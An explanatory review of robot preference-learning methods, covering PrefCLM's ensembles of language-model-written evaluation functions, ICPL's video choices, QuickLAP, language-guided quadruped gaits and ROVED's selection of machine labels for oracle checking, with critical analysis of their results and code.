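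The label flips because the second model's margin for the curve is now larger than the first model's margin for the direct path. In a group of ten, four models at 0.30 for the direct path and 0.70 for the curve would outweigh six that stayed at 0.60 and 0.40. This is useful after a comment because some models may change only a minor setting while others add the criterion the user asked for.

However, a plain average of the shares would have done the same. It gives 0.45 to 0.55 in the example and also needs four models out of ten. Wang and colleagues compared Dempster's rule only with majority voting, so the rule's advantage may come simply from using the scores.

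Unlike an average, the rule can let a single extreme model decide the label. Suppose a model interprets "too direct" literally and scores every straight approach zero. Its shares are then 0 for the direct path and 1 for the curve, so it puts all its belief on the curve and leaves none undecided. The rule discards any belief in the direct path because it contradicts this model. It therefore picks the curve even if the other nine models score the direct path higher.

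PrefCLM can't choose "undecided" when $\varphi$ is 0.3 and the scores are positive. A model that scores both segments equally still assigns 0.35 to each and only 0.30 to "undecided", and combining it with other models shrinks the "undecided" share further. Unless the two segments tie exactly, PrefCLM will therefore prefer one even when the user would call them equally good.

After the models rewrite their functions, PrefCLM rescores the stored segments along with new ones. It then replaces the old preference labels, which PEBBLE on its own would keep, and retrains the reward model on the new labels. In the paper's feeding study, training took about two hours after each round of comments before the participant could try the result.

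Some of the user's meaning can still get lost at this stage. An evaluation function can measure the curvature of a whole path, but the reward model scores single moments, so it may have to learn a substitute for curvature, such as a higher reward for positions to one side of the straight line.

### Does a group of models work better than one?

Wang and colleagues tested groups of different sizes on a button-pressing task, measured by success rate, and on a simulated walker, measured by return (maximum 1,000). None of these runs used screening or comments. The figures are end-of-training averages over five runs.

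| Language models | Button, fused | Button, majority | Walker, fused | Walker, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | – | 479 | – |
| 3 copies | 37% | 31% | 719 | 598 |
| 10 copies | 75% | 58% | 847 | 760 |
| 20 copies | 64% | 50% | 845 | 816 |
| 3 different models | 41% | 38% | 642 | 569 |

Ten copies did far better than one on both tasks, and fusion beat majority voting in every comparison. Twenty copies did no better than ten. With twenty copies, the robot's success rate on the button task peaked at 99 per cent but fell to 64 per cent by the end. A mixed group of GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 had no clear advantage over three copies of GPT-4, though this test can't separate the effect of variety from that of each model's ability.

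These were GPT-4-class models of 2024, far weaker at writing code than current ones, so a single model would probably do much better today, and a large group might help less. Results with GPT-3.5, an even weaker model, suggest this, since grouping made up for much of its weakness. One copy brought the walker to only 322, while three copies reached 582, above the 479 of a single GPT-4.

With ten models, PrefCLM roughly matched a scripted teacher on most of the six benchmark tasks and beat it on pressing a button and unlocking a door. On a running task, the robot trained by the scripted teacher earned a higher return but hopped on its back leg, while PrefCLM's robot ran on both legs.

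Even without screening, PrefCLM also beat PrefEVO, a single-model alternative that Wang and colleagues adapted from Eureka. PrefEVO generates 16 functions in each of five rounds and selects the one that agrees best with the expert's 15 labels. Fifteen labels are little evidence for choosing one function from so many, whereas combining functions can average out their individual faults.

The paper's appendix reports a test that added two rounds of human feedback to the benchmark tasks. Both systems improved, and PrefCLM still performed better than the other. Performance was measured by the benchmark's return or success rate, so the test shows only that comments can help a robot do a standard task better. The feeding study, by contrast, was designed to fit the robot to one person's preferences.

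### When the models misread the comment

"Less direct" is easy to misread. A model might reward the ratio of path length to straight-line distance. A smooth semicircle scores about 1.57, but so does a zigzag of the same length, so the robot could satisfy the criterion with a jerky approach that the user likes even less. Functions that reward smoothness would score the zigzag lower, so using a varied group of functions offers some protection.

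That protection depends on the models making different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far they do, using nine language models from seven developers. The tasks were about text, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. If the average correlation between the errors of two models is $\bar\phi$, then $k$ models are worth

$$n = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

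independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. The group was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member 71.8 per cent. Independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap.

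*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* found that two models are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they share a developer or an architecture. PrefCLM's ten copies of one model probably have even more in common. The paper also found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors. So stronger models should misread a comment less often, but when they do, more of the group may misread it in the same way.

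This seems to conflict with the large gain from one copy to ten in the simulations. That gain probably came from reducing the effect of accidental coding faults, which vary from copy to copy, unlike a shared misreading.

Dempster's rule makes this worse because it treats each model as independent evidence. If ten copies of one model each favour the direct path by 0.55 to 0.45, the fused belief in that path is 0.76. The label records only which path won, so it doesn't become stronger, but anyone who used the fused belief to decide which labels a person should check would trust this one too much.

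#### Variables the code doesn't have

The prompt limits the models to the variables in the robot's recording. These are enough to assess the shape of the path because they include the spoon's position. But none of them measures sound, so a model can't directly check a user's complaint that the arm is too loud. It might use joint speed as a substitute, which would help only if speed causes the noise.

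One of the published examples contains a substitution like this. A button-pressing function has a term for force, but the recording has no force reading, so the function uses the size of the robot's action instead and compares it with an "ideal" force of 1.0. The function's comments call this value a placeholder, although the prompt had told the model to avoid placeholders. When a quantity is missing altogether, rewriting the code isn't enough, and the robot's inputs have to change. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior (2026)* also uses language to approach this problem.

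#### Code that runs but scores the wrong thing

PrefCLM asks a model to repair its code only when the code crashes. It does not check whether a revised function measures what the user meant, and the examples in the appendix show that code that runs can still get a lot wrong.

The same button-pressing function reserves 30 per cent of its score for completing the task, but awards it only if the gripper's position exactly equals the button's, which will almost never happen. A walking function subtracts 100 points for a fall, which breaks the conversion of scores into shares. If one segment scores 1 and another, in which the robot falls, scores −99, their sum is −98. The formula as published then gives the good segment a share of −0.01 and the segment with the fall a share of 1.01, so it ranks the fall higher.

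The feeding function has a fault in the term that should make the movement gentle. As printed, it takes only the first three rows of the recording and computes differences between rows three times in succession, which leaves no rows to average. In Python, the result is "not a number", which makes the whole score unusable without stopping the program. The code that ran in the study was presumably different, but an automatic repair step that runs only after a crash wouldn't have caught this fault.

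For now, the only check is for the user to try the retrained robot and comment again. That can work, but it is slow, and if the arm still moves badly, the user can't tell whether the models misinterpreted the comment, wrote faulty code or needed more training.

### Later systems that use comments

Before PrefCLM, Text2Reward already used comments to revise code. Users watched the trained robot and said what it did badly, and a language model rewrote the reward code, as *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning (2025)* describes. PrefCLM extended this to a group of models that produce preference labels.

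In PRIMT, the most direct successor to PrefCLM, Wang and colleagues dropped user comments and evaluation functions and had AI models judge each pair directly. On a physical arm, PRIMT lifted a block in 7 of 10 trials and stacked one block on another in 6 of 10, while PrefCLM, run without screening or comments, succeeded in 4 and 2 of 10. But the AI models for PRIMT cost about $80 to $124 per task. If a user's comment changed the criteria, researchers would have to pay for many of those judgements again, whereas rerunning an evaluation function costs almost nothing.

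#### Checking the translation

In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) studied how to turn users' comments into criteria. Ten adults with paralysis watched videos of a robot preparing a meal and commented on it. A language model turned their comments into decision trees that set the robot's speed, its distance from the user and how often it announced what it was doing. The trees control these settings directly, without preference labels or a reward model, but the problem of translating comments into criteria is the same.

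In early trials, the model made severe logical errors when it turned comments directly into rules. Shankar and colleagues therefore had the model first infer the physical or psychological need behind each comment, using a standard framework from occupational therapy. For example, "That scared me, it's too fast!" could mean the robot should move more slowly everywhere or only when it approaches the user, and the model has to determine which before it writes a rule.

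The program generates ten versions of the trees, and a second AI model picks the best-formed one. This model checks that each question concerns one observable fact and has a yes and a no branch, and that every path ends in a valid setting. It spotted deliberately inserted faults with 97 per cent accuracy. But it is instructed to ignore the clinical logic, so it would pass a well-formed rule that speeds the robot up near a frightened user. People checked the meaning of the rules. Two experts traced all 42 inferred preferences into the trees and found every one correctly represented, and therapists and participants reviewed the results.

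The study also shows that comments are worth using because they save time. Participants took about six minutes on average to give them. A full set of pairwise comparisons would have required 153 choices, and participants made about 41 before reaching a 30-minute limit.

#### Replacing the user's comment with an AI critique

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) automates the step where a person watches the robot and says what is wrong. The user describes a behaviour once, such as trotting for a four-legged robot. After each round of training, a video-language model compares video of the robot's movement with the description, and other language models use its critique to revise the reward code. The program stores every version of the code with its results, so it can return to an earlier one if a revision makes the results worse. Being able to go back would be just as useful if the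 models misread a human comment.

On three unusual gaits, a panel of AI judges gave the full system 3.98 out of 5 for matching the description. The score fell to 2.80 without the stored history, and to 1.84 when both the history and the video critique were removed. People preferred the full system's behaviour to that of earlier methods in 51 to 63 per cent of comparisons, a modest advantage at best. They were judging how well the robot matched a fixed description, so the result provides little evidence about individual taste.

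The AI judges were also unreliable. They gave a version of LAPP 3.94 out of 5 for trotting, although it scored 0 per cent on a measure calculated from the robot's movements. An AI critic can save the user from describing obvious failures, but it can miss the details of movement that the user cares about. It also has no information about what the user wants beyond the original description.

#### Showing what the words mean

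A comment becomes clearer if the user also demonstrates what they mean. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines spoken comments with physical corrections, such as a push on the robot's arm. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and a push usually changes several of them at once. If the user pushes the feeding arm sideways, the path becomes more curved, but the spoon may also slow down, so the push alone doesn't show which change the user wanted.

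A language model reads the comment and picks out the features it concerns. For each one, it suggests a change in the weight, $\mu$, and states how confident it is. The change in weight that best fits both the push and the comment is

$$\Delta w = \frac{\Delta\Phi + \mu/\sigma^2}{1/s^2 + 1/\sigma^2}$$

Here $\Delta\Phi$ is how much the push changed the feature, and $\sigma^2$ is the uncertainty of the language model's suggestion. $s^2$ controls how freely the weight can change, and it is much larger for features the comment mentions.

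Suppose the push raises both curvature and slowness by 1, and the user says "less direct". For curvature, let $s^2 = 1$, $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$. The curvature weight then rises by $(1 + 0.5)/(1 + 1) = 0.75$. The comment doesn't mention speed, so for slowness let $s^2 = 0.01$, with a very large $\sigma^2$. The slowness weight rises by only 0.01. A vague comment would have made the language model more uncertain and given the push more influence.

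In simulated driving and robot arm tasks, this reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70 per cent compared with using pushes alone or combining the two signals with simpler rules. But it requires the user to push the robot, which many people who need a feeding arm can't do.

Users can also show what a comment means by comparing recordings. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation (2026)*, people name a criterion in their own words and choose which of two recordings better meets it. A single reward model takes those words as input and learns to score recordings by that criterion, so a new criterion doesn't require new code. If a user writes "gentle" and picks the approach that slows down near the mouth, their choice shows what they mean by the word. Users again do some of the work that comments were supposed to spare them, but each comparison now comes with a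 reason.

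## How can a user's choice between videos steer reward code written by a language model?

Someone who can't say what is wrong with a movement may still recognise a better one. In-context preference learning (ICPL) uses that ability to correct reward code. A language model writes several reward functions, the robot learns a policy from each, and a person watches videos of the results and picks the best and the worst. The language model then gets the code behind those two videos and writes new code. Yu, Tan and colleagues published the method in *ICPL* (*Reinforcement Learning Journal*, 2026), after a first preprint in October 2024.

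ICPL trains the robot directly on the reward code, without the reward model that PrefCLM uses. The user's choices go into the language model's prompt as examples. The "in-context" in ICPL's name means that the language model learns only from the prompt and its parameters stay the same.

### Five rounds and 49 comparisons

Each round has the same steps:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and the code that defines what the robot records, and writes six reward functions. If one doesn't run, the model writes a replacement.
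2. The robot trains a separate policy on each function, and the program makes a video of each policy.
3. The person picks the best video and then the worst.
4. The program adds the code behind those two videos to the prompt, marked as a good and a bad example. With each it includes a reward trace, a record of how every term in the reward changed during training. It also adds the traces of the best functions from earlier rounds, and a second language model's description of how each of those differs from the one before.
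5. The language model writes six new functions, with an instruction to build on the good example and not on the bad one.

After five rounds, the person compares the five winners and picks the final one.

The traces help the model debug its code. If a term hardly changes during training, the robot isn't learning from it, and the prompt suggests rescaling, rewriting or dropping it. Each round therefore gives the model information about what the person liked and which parts of the code were working.

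Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. That makes nine per round and 45 over five rounds. Choosing among the five winners takes four more, for a total of 49. With $K$ videos per round and $N$ rounds, the number of comparisons is

$$Q = N(2K-3) + (N-1) = 2N(K-1) - 1$$

Only 36 of the 49 choices can influence the code, because the person makes the 13 in the fifth round after the model has written its last functions. Nine of those 13 help select the final video, and the four that identify the round's worst video have no effect.

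### What feedback adds when a program does the choosing

Yu and colleagues first tested ICPL with a scripted teacher, which picked the videos with the highest and lowest scores on each task's official measure. On the two easiest of the nine simulated tasks, every method reached the maximum score. The table gives the scores on the other seven, where higher is better. Negative scores measure error, so zero is the best possible score on those tasks.

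| Task | PEBBLE, 49 comparisons | PEBBLE, 15,000 | No feedback | ICPL, 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter hovers at a point | −0.901 | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.020 |
| Robot dog follows commands | −1.336 | −0.730 | −0.016 | −0.007 |
| Four-legged "Ant" runs | 5.99 | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 |
| Humanoid runs | 3.67 | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 |
| Arm opens a cabinet | 0.05 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shadow hand turns an object | 0.26 | 0.25 | 9.48 | 13.23 |
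| Allegro hand turns an object | 0.15 | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 |

ICPL beat PEBBLE on all seven tasks, even when PEBBLE had about 300 times as many comparisons. But the language model also beat PEBBLE on all seven with no feedback on its reward functions, even when PEBBLE had 15,000 comparisons. In that control, which Yu and colleagues call OpenLoop, the model writes as many functions as in ICPL, 30 per experiment. Much of the reduction in comparisons therefore comes from the model's existing ability to write a reward for running or for turning an object, whereas PEBBLE has to learn everything from labels.

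Comparing ICPL with OpenLoop shows whether feedback steers the code. Feedback raised the score by 40 per cent for the Shadow hand, 29 per cent for the Ant, 11 per cent for the humanoid and 5 per cent for the Allegro hand. It made no difference to the cabinet task, which the model had already solved.

These figures are less precise than they look. Each is the best policy's score from five experiments, which means the best of 150 policies for ICPL and OpenLoop but the best of five runs for PEBBLE. In the published version, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this measure reflects the strongest candidate, and they report that ICPL's average was also better than the older methods'. They also gave the true task scores to a version of Eureka, the code-writing system, and expected its results to be roughly the best ICPL could achieve. ICPL beat it by 11 per cent on the Ant and 15 per cent on the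 Shadow hand. Having less information about the true score is unlikely to have helped ICPL, so differences of that size may well be luck.

OpenLoop removes the teacher's choices, but also the traces and the earlier code the model would improve, so some of ICPL's gain could come from debugging rather than from the teacher's preferences. A control that kept the traces but picked the good and bad examples at random would separate the two, but Yu and colleagues don't report one. They did try removing the bad example together with the earlier traces and the descriptions of differences. The Ant's score hardly changed, at 11.97, and the Shadow hand's rose slightly to 13.66, but the humanoid's fell to 8.21 and the cabinet's to 0.51. These results leave it unclear whether picking the worst video is worth the extra comparisons.

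In their preprint, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) drew a stronger conclusion from nearly the same data. They described the improvement over rounds as "relatively monotonic" and took it as a sign that the language model was learning preferences. The published paper claims only that reward functions improve with preference feedback. It also changes PEBBLE's score on the quadcopter task with 49 comparisons from −1.191 to −0.901, which doesn't affect the ranking.

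### Volunteers instead of a program

Five volunteers then chose between videos for five of the tasks. Yu and colleagues left out the three tasks that the model could solve without feedback. They also left out the robot dog, because people couldn't tell from a video whether it was following its commands. The feeding arm would have a similar problem, because a video can show whether the spoon's path curves but not how hard the spoon presses on a lip.

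| Task | No feedback | Scripted teacher | Volunteers | Volunteers' gain over no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 | 55% |
| Ant | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 | 19% |
| Humanoid | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 | 1% |
| Shadow hand | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 | 13% |
| Allegro hand | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 | 1% |

The volunteers' scores were below the scripted teacher's on four tasks and about equal on the quadcopter. They were higher than the scores without feedback on all five tasks, but Yu and colleagues count an improvement on only three, without explaining why. Presumably they treat the 1 per cent gains for the humanoid and the Allegro hand as ties. The humanoid's gain was 0.09, while the standard deviation across experiments without feedback was 1.63.

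The other three gains aren't secure by that standard either. The Ant gained 1.79 against a standard deviation of 2.35, the Shadow hand 1.26 against 2.44, and the quadcopter 0.02 against 0.32. The average gain of about 18 per cent also depends heavily on the quadcopter, whose score is so close to zero that a small improvement is a large percentage. Without the quadcopter, the average is about 9 per cent.

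Two features of the set-up bias the comparison in opposite directions. In the runs without feedback, the experimenters picked the winner by its true score, while the volunteers had to choose their final video by eye, which puts them at a disadvantage. But GPT-4o wrote the reward code in the volunteers' trials, while the scores without feedback come from the earlier experiments, which used an older version of GPT-4. Some of the volunteers' gain could therefore come from the change of model. A current model would probably score higher without feedback, leaving less room for a person to improve the results on standard tasks like these.

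In the preprint, Yu and colleagues describe a humanoid trial in which the method tolerated two wrong choices by the volunteer. In the first round, the volunteer had to pick the fastest of six runners without seeing their scores, which were 0.6, 2.7, 4.5, 0.2, 2.5 and 5.9. The volunteer ruled out the two that mostly spun around and the two slower runners, but chose the 4.5 over the 5.9 because the two robots ran in slightly different directions, which made their speeds hard to compare. In the fourth round the volunteer again chose the second-best. Even so, the chosen policies scored 4.5, 6.1, 6.8, 6.4 and 7.0 over the five rounds. Choosing the second-best runner does little harm because its code is also a reasonable place to start.

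All five tasks have a known goal, such as running as fast as possible. The volunteers judged how well each robot met that goal and weren't asked what they liked, so the trials measure how well people can replace a scripted teacher.

### The humanoid jump

Yu and colleagues asked a language model for reward code that would make a humanoid "jump like a real human", a goal nobody had written as an equation. The model's first attempts usually produced what they call a leg-lift jump, in which the robot raises one leg and then pushes off with the other. A scripted teacher that measured height would probably have chosen this jump because it gets the robot off the ground. Yu and colleagues report that code starting from a leg-lift jump improved little in later rounds.

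In the first round, the volunteer chose a robot that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs, although it never left the ground. Other robots were doing better by the obvious measure, but the volunteer could see that this one was moving in the right way, which the measure didn't capture. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it took off.

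Yu and colleagues then showed 20 other people this jump and the best one produced without feedback, in random order. The jump without feedback had a fair chance, since a volunteer had picked it from five experiments of 36 videos each. Seventeen of the 20 preferred the ICPL jump. If the judges had no real preference and each chose at random, the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be

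$$p = 2\cdot\frac{\binom{20}{17}+\binom{20}{18}+\binom{20}{19}+\binom{20}{20}}{2^{20}} = \frac{2 \times 1351}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.003$$

So chance probably doesn't explain the vote. But all 20 people judged the same pair of videos, so the calculation applies only to that pair. Two volunteers worked on the task, and the preprint gives a full account of one successful trial, so it's unclear how often a person could steer the robot to a jump this good.

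The vote also doesn't test personalisation. The judges hadn't steered the robot themselves, and they applied a standard that most people share, since everyone has seen a human jump. A test of individual taste would have two users steer the same robot towards different jumps, then check whether each preferred their own.

From the first round to the fifth, the reward code in this trial kept the same four terms, for upward movement, sideways drift, contact force and the leg joints, and changed mainly how sensitive each one was. None of the terms covers using both legs or lowering the upper body. A comment in the code describes the joint term as encouraging movement, but the formula gives the highest reward when the leg joints stay near their zero position. The volunteer's choices led to settings that happened to produce the right jump, but someone reading the code couldn't tell what the volunteer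 had wanted. If the same settings were used on a different robot, the two-legged jump might disappear.

### What a choice conveys and what a comment conveys

Before ICPL, people steered reward code with comments, as Xie, Zhao and colleagues did in *Text2Reward* (2023). When the first version of the code had been written with a worked example to follow, two rounds of comments raised the success rate at stacking one cube on another from zero to nearly 100 per cent. Comments helped less when there had been no example. In another test, a four-legged robot told to lie down ended up the wrong way round, and one sentence about which way its torso should face fixed this. The researchers gave all the comments themselves, although they looked only at the videos and learning curves, not the code.

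*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) taught a simulated humanoid to run in a similar way, with one reward function per round. The person commented that the second version walked like a duck, with its torso very low. The next version hopped on one foot. When the language model fixed that, it dropped the penalty for a low torso, so the person had to ask for it back. Twenty students who hadn't worked on the project then compared the result with the best runner that Eureka had produced automatically. A large majority preferred the one trained on comments, which was slower but steadier. As with the ICPL jump, the judges hadn't given the feedback.

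A user can ask in a comment for something that no video has shown. If all six versions of the feeding arm bring the spoon straight to the mouth, the user can say "less direct", but can't express that by choosing among the six. Yu and colleagues found that ICPL's results depend on how varied the first reward functions are, and they rely on the language model to supply that variety.

When a user picks the best and worst of six videos, the language model receives one of only 30 possible answers, without the reason a comment would give. Suppose the spoon's approach in the user's favourite video is both more curved and slower than in the others. The model can compare the code behind the best and worst videos, but if the two functions differ in how they treat speed and curvature, the choice doesn't show which difference mattered. The model may then make the spoon even slower when the user only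 wanted the curve. Later rounds can correct this if they include a fast, curved approach for the user to pick.

But a user who gives feedback in words has to know what to say. The instruction "Jump like a real human" had already produced leg-lift jumps. When choosing between videos, the volunteer didn't have to explain that a human bends at the hips or pushes off with both feet. A choice is also harder to misread, because even if the model infers the wrong reason for it, it can't be wrong about which video the user preferred. Yu and colleagues suggest letting participants also explain their choices.

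The main drawback of ICPL is the waiting. The robot has to learn six new policies before there is anything to compare, so a participant waits several hours between rounds. Someone who dislikes how the robot feeds them at breakfast wouldn't see the first correction until the afternoon. With a scripted teacher making the choices, a full experiment on the most demanding task took about 16 hours, roughly as long as PEBBLE. With a person, each experiment took two to three days, and only a small part of that was spent watching videos.

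### Choosing without retraining

The user does not have to wait if the robot has already learned the behaviours they will choose between. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025) trained a single policy to control a small four-legged robot. The policy takes five numbers as part of its input, and changing them immediately changes how the robot walks. One number sets the speed, one sets the tilt of the body, and three select a trot, a pace or a bound.

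The user asks for a mood, such as "playful", and GPT-4 suggests four sets of numbers. The robot demonstrates all four and the user ranks them, which gives six pairwise comparisons. A program then uses the Bradley-Terry model to find the five numbers that best fit the ranking. To get many more comparisons, it cuts each recording into short pieces and treats every piece of a preferred walk as better than every piece of a less preferred one. This adds no new information from the user, and it would skew the five numbers if the user had liked only how a walk ended.

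In the first of two studies, 11 people watched videos of walks meant to look happy, sad, scared, angry or excited. They preferred the new method's walks to the alternatives in 76 per cent of comparisons. The rankings that shaped these walks came from a scripted teacher based on an expert's settings. When GPT-4 ranked its own suggestions instead, the average rating for how well the walks matched the mood fell from 5.5 to 3.9 out of 7. The ranking helped only when it added information the language model didn't already have.

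The second study comes closer to testing personalisation, because the people who gave the feedback also judged the results. Five participants each chose two moods, ranked the candidates and then rated the final walks from 1 to 7, using their own idea of the mood rather than an expert's.

| How the walk was made | Average rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's suggestion alone | 3.9 |
| GPT-4's suggestion, revised after comments | 4.2 |
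| User's ranking of four random walks | 4.0 |
| User's ranking of four walks suggested by GPT-4 | 5.5 |

Participants preferred the combined method in 23 of 30 comparisons (77 per cent). Comments alone barely improved on the first suggestion, and ranking random gaits was no better. Clark and colleagues think most people lack the words to describe a gait precisely, and that random candidates are too far from the target for a single ranking to help much. The study had only five participants, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain, but the pattern fits the humanoid jump, where choices refined candidates generated from words.

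The session took about 20 minutes, including the alternatives. This speed depends on engineers deciding in advance what a user might want to change. A feeding arm built this way could offer a gentler curve within seconds if curvature were one of its inputs, but otherwise no ranking could produce one. Clark and colleagues expect that more inputs would make it harder to find the right settings from so few choices.

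## Which machine labels should a person be asked to check?

A user can easily rank four walks, but a reward model for a new task may need tens of thousands of labels. If an AI supplies them, the user can check only a small share, so a program has to select which ones. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) built a system for this called ROVED, described in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*. An AI model labels every pair, and the program sends some of the labels about which the reward model is uncertain to an oracle. On simulated tasks, this cut the number of oracle labels by at least half. The method works best against scattered mistakes. If the AI and the reward model share a mistake, the program has no basis for selecting that label, and an AI that misses a user's taste can easily pass that mistake on to the reward model.

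### Asking where the reward model is unsure

The older approach is active preference learning. As *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) describes it, the program looks for the comparison whose answer should change its beliefs about the reward the most. A common way to estimate this is to train several reward models on the same labels and see where they disagree:

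$$\text{Information} = H(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each prediction})$$

$H$ is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. Suppose one reward model gives the curved approach a 0.9 chance of being preferred and another gives it 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The formula gives the difference, 0.53 bits, because the person's answer would help show which model is wrong. If both models predict 0.5, the formula gives zero because they agree that either answer is equally likely.

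The same idea works for choosing between two AI judges. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) applies it to text, sending a pair to a stronger, more expensive model only when the reward model's uncertainty is high.

These methods choose which unlabelled pairs to ask about. In ROVED every pair already has an AI label, so the program can also check whether that label looks wrong.

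### Keep, flip or ask

ROVED gets its labels from LIV, a vision-language embedding model like CLIP. ROVED adds up LIV's scores for the images in each of two 50-step segments and labels the segment with the higher total as better. This takes less than 0.009 seconds per pair, compared with about 5 seconds for a query to Gemini-1.5-Pro, a large vision-language model.

Adding up the scores would probably bias the labels for a feeding arm toward faster approaches. If the images that best match "bring the spoon to the mouth" are those with the spoon near the mouth, an approach that gets there sooner will have more high-scoring images. A quick, straight path would then get a higher total than a slow, curved one, even if nothing else about it raised its LIV scores.

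The program then compares each label with the reward model's own prediction. It measures the gap by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which has a simple form when the label picks one side:

$$D = -\ln P(\text{label})$$

$P(\text{label})$ is the probability the reward model gives to the label's answer, so $D$ equals the training loss for that label.

The thresholds come from a noise filter by Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*. Suppose the reward model's loss on correct labels is never more than $\rho$. It then gives every correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, and every wrong answer at most $1-e^{-\rho}$. A wrong label must therefore have a divergence of at least

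$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

Any label below this bound should be correct, provided the reward model really does predict the correct answers that well. The program can't know which labels are correct, so it sets $\rho$ to the largest loss among the labels it trusted in the last update. It also adds a margin, because the robot's behaviour keeps changing and even correct labels can look surprising:

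$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2} + \beta s$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the divergences, and $\beta$ falls from 3 to 1 during training, which makes the filter stricter. The upper threshold is fixed at $3\ln 10$, or about 6.9. A label's divergence exceeds it if the reward model gives the labeled answer a probability below one in a thousand.

Suppose LIV labels the straight approach as better than the curved one. Let $\rho = 0.31$, $s = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, so that the lower threshold is about 1.8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.16. What happens to the label depends on the reward model:

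| Reward model's probability for "straight" | Divergence | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.92 | Keeps the label "straight" |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | May ask the oracle |
| 0.0005 | 7.60 | Flips the label to "curved" |

With these thresholds, the program asks a person only when the reward model leans clearly against the AI's label. If the reward model is undecided, with a probability of 0.5, the divergence is 0.69 and the label stands.

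The "one in a thousand" threshold for flipping a label is also easier to meet than it sounds. The reward model scores each moment between −1 and 1, and a segment has 50 moments. The program can reverse a label without asking anyone once the two segments' totals differ by 6.9, an average of only 0.14 per moment.

### What the answers train

ROVED first trains both the reward model and the labeller on 250 oracle labels. Then, every 3,000 steps, it draws 128 pairs, labels them with LIV and sorts them. It sends up to 32 randomly chosen doubtful pairs to the oracle and leaves the other doubtful pairs out of the reward model's training for that update.

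LIV stays frozen while the user's answers train two small networks on top of it, one for the text and one for the images. These networks change the scores that decide later labels. If the user repeatedly chooses the curved approach, curved approaches can begin to score higher, even in pairs the user never saw.

The image network also learns to predict the action that connects the images before and after a movement, which requires no labels. Ghosh and colleagues added this "dynamics loss" because the oracle's answers mostly concern the robot's clumsy early behaviour, but the labeller also has to work on the better behaviour that comes later.

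Ablation tests removed one part of ROVED at a time. Without the dynamics loss, the robot's success rate rose at first and then fell. The same happened without the added networks, when the oracle's answers trained only the reward model. When the oracle labelled random pairs instead of doubtful ones, the robot did worse than with the full method but could still beat PEBBLE with the same number of oracle labels. ROVED's advantage therefore comes partly from the extra AI labels and from adapting the labeller, as well as from choosing doubtful pairs for the oracle.

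### How many labels ROVED saves

Ghosh and colleagues tested ROVED on eight simulated arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with five runs per task. For each task, they first looked for the smallest number of labels that gave PEBBLE a success rate above 50 per cent. ROVED then matched PEBBLE's performance with 50 to 80 per cent fewer oracle labels. The project page for *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) gives the counts for four tasks:

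| Task | ROVED | PEBBLE | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a door | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Closing a window | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Pressing a button | 1,500 | 4,000 | 62.5% |
| Opening a drawer | 5,000 | 25,000 | 80% |

These counts exclude the AI's labels. ROVED's reward model trained on 30,000 labels per task in total, so the oracle supplied about 3 per cent of the labels for the door-closing task.

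The adapted labeller can also help with a related task. After learning to open a door, ROVED needed 2,500 oracle labels to learn to open a drawer as well as PEBBLE did with 25,000, or 90 per cent fewer. After learning to close a window, it needed at least 75 per cent fewer labels to learn to open one. These figures exclude the labels used on the first task.

The savings are large, but at about 1,000 labels an hour, one person would still need an hour to teach a robot to close a door and five hours to teach it to open a drawer. After the first 250 labels for the door, the remaining 750 would come in at least 24 separate batches.

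#### Who was the oracle?

ROVED's oracle can be a person or a large vision-language model, but Ghosh and colleagues don't say who labelled the pairs in the main experiments. It was almost certainly a scripted teacher, because PEBBLE's five runs on the drawer task alone needed 125,000 labels, which would take a person about 125 hours. Wu and colleagues also note that many systems and benchmarks in this field use scripted teachers.

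An earlier version, *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025), could mislead readers because it calls the labels "human feedback" but also describes no human participants. It presented nearly the same method under the name PrefVLM, which matched PEBBLE on five tasks with 1,000 labels instead of 2,000, or 500 after transfer from a related task.

A separate test on a few tasks used Gemini-1.5-Pro as the oracle. ROVED with 10,000 queries did at least as well as RL-VLM-F with 20,000. At 5 seconds per query, that would save about 14 hours of waiting.

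All these results measure success on standard tasks, not whether ROVED would find the labels that conflict with a particular user's taste.

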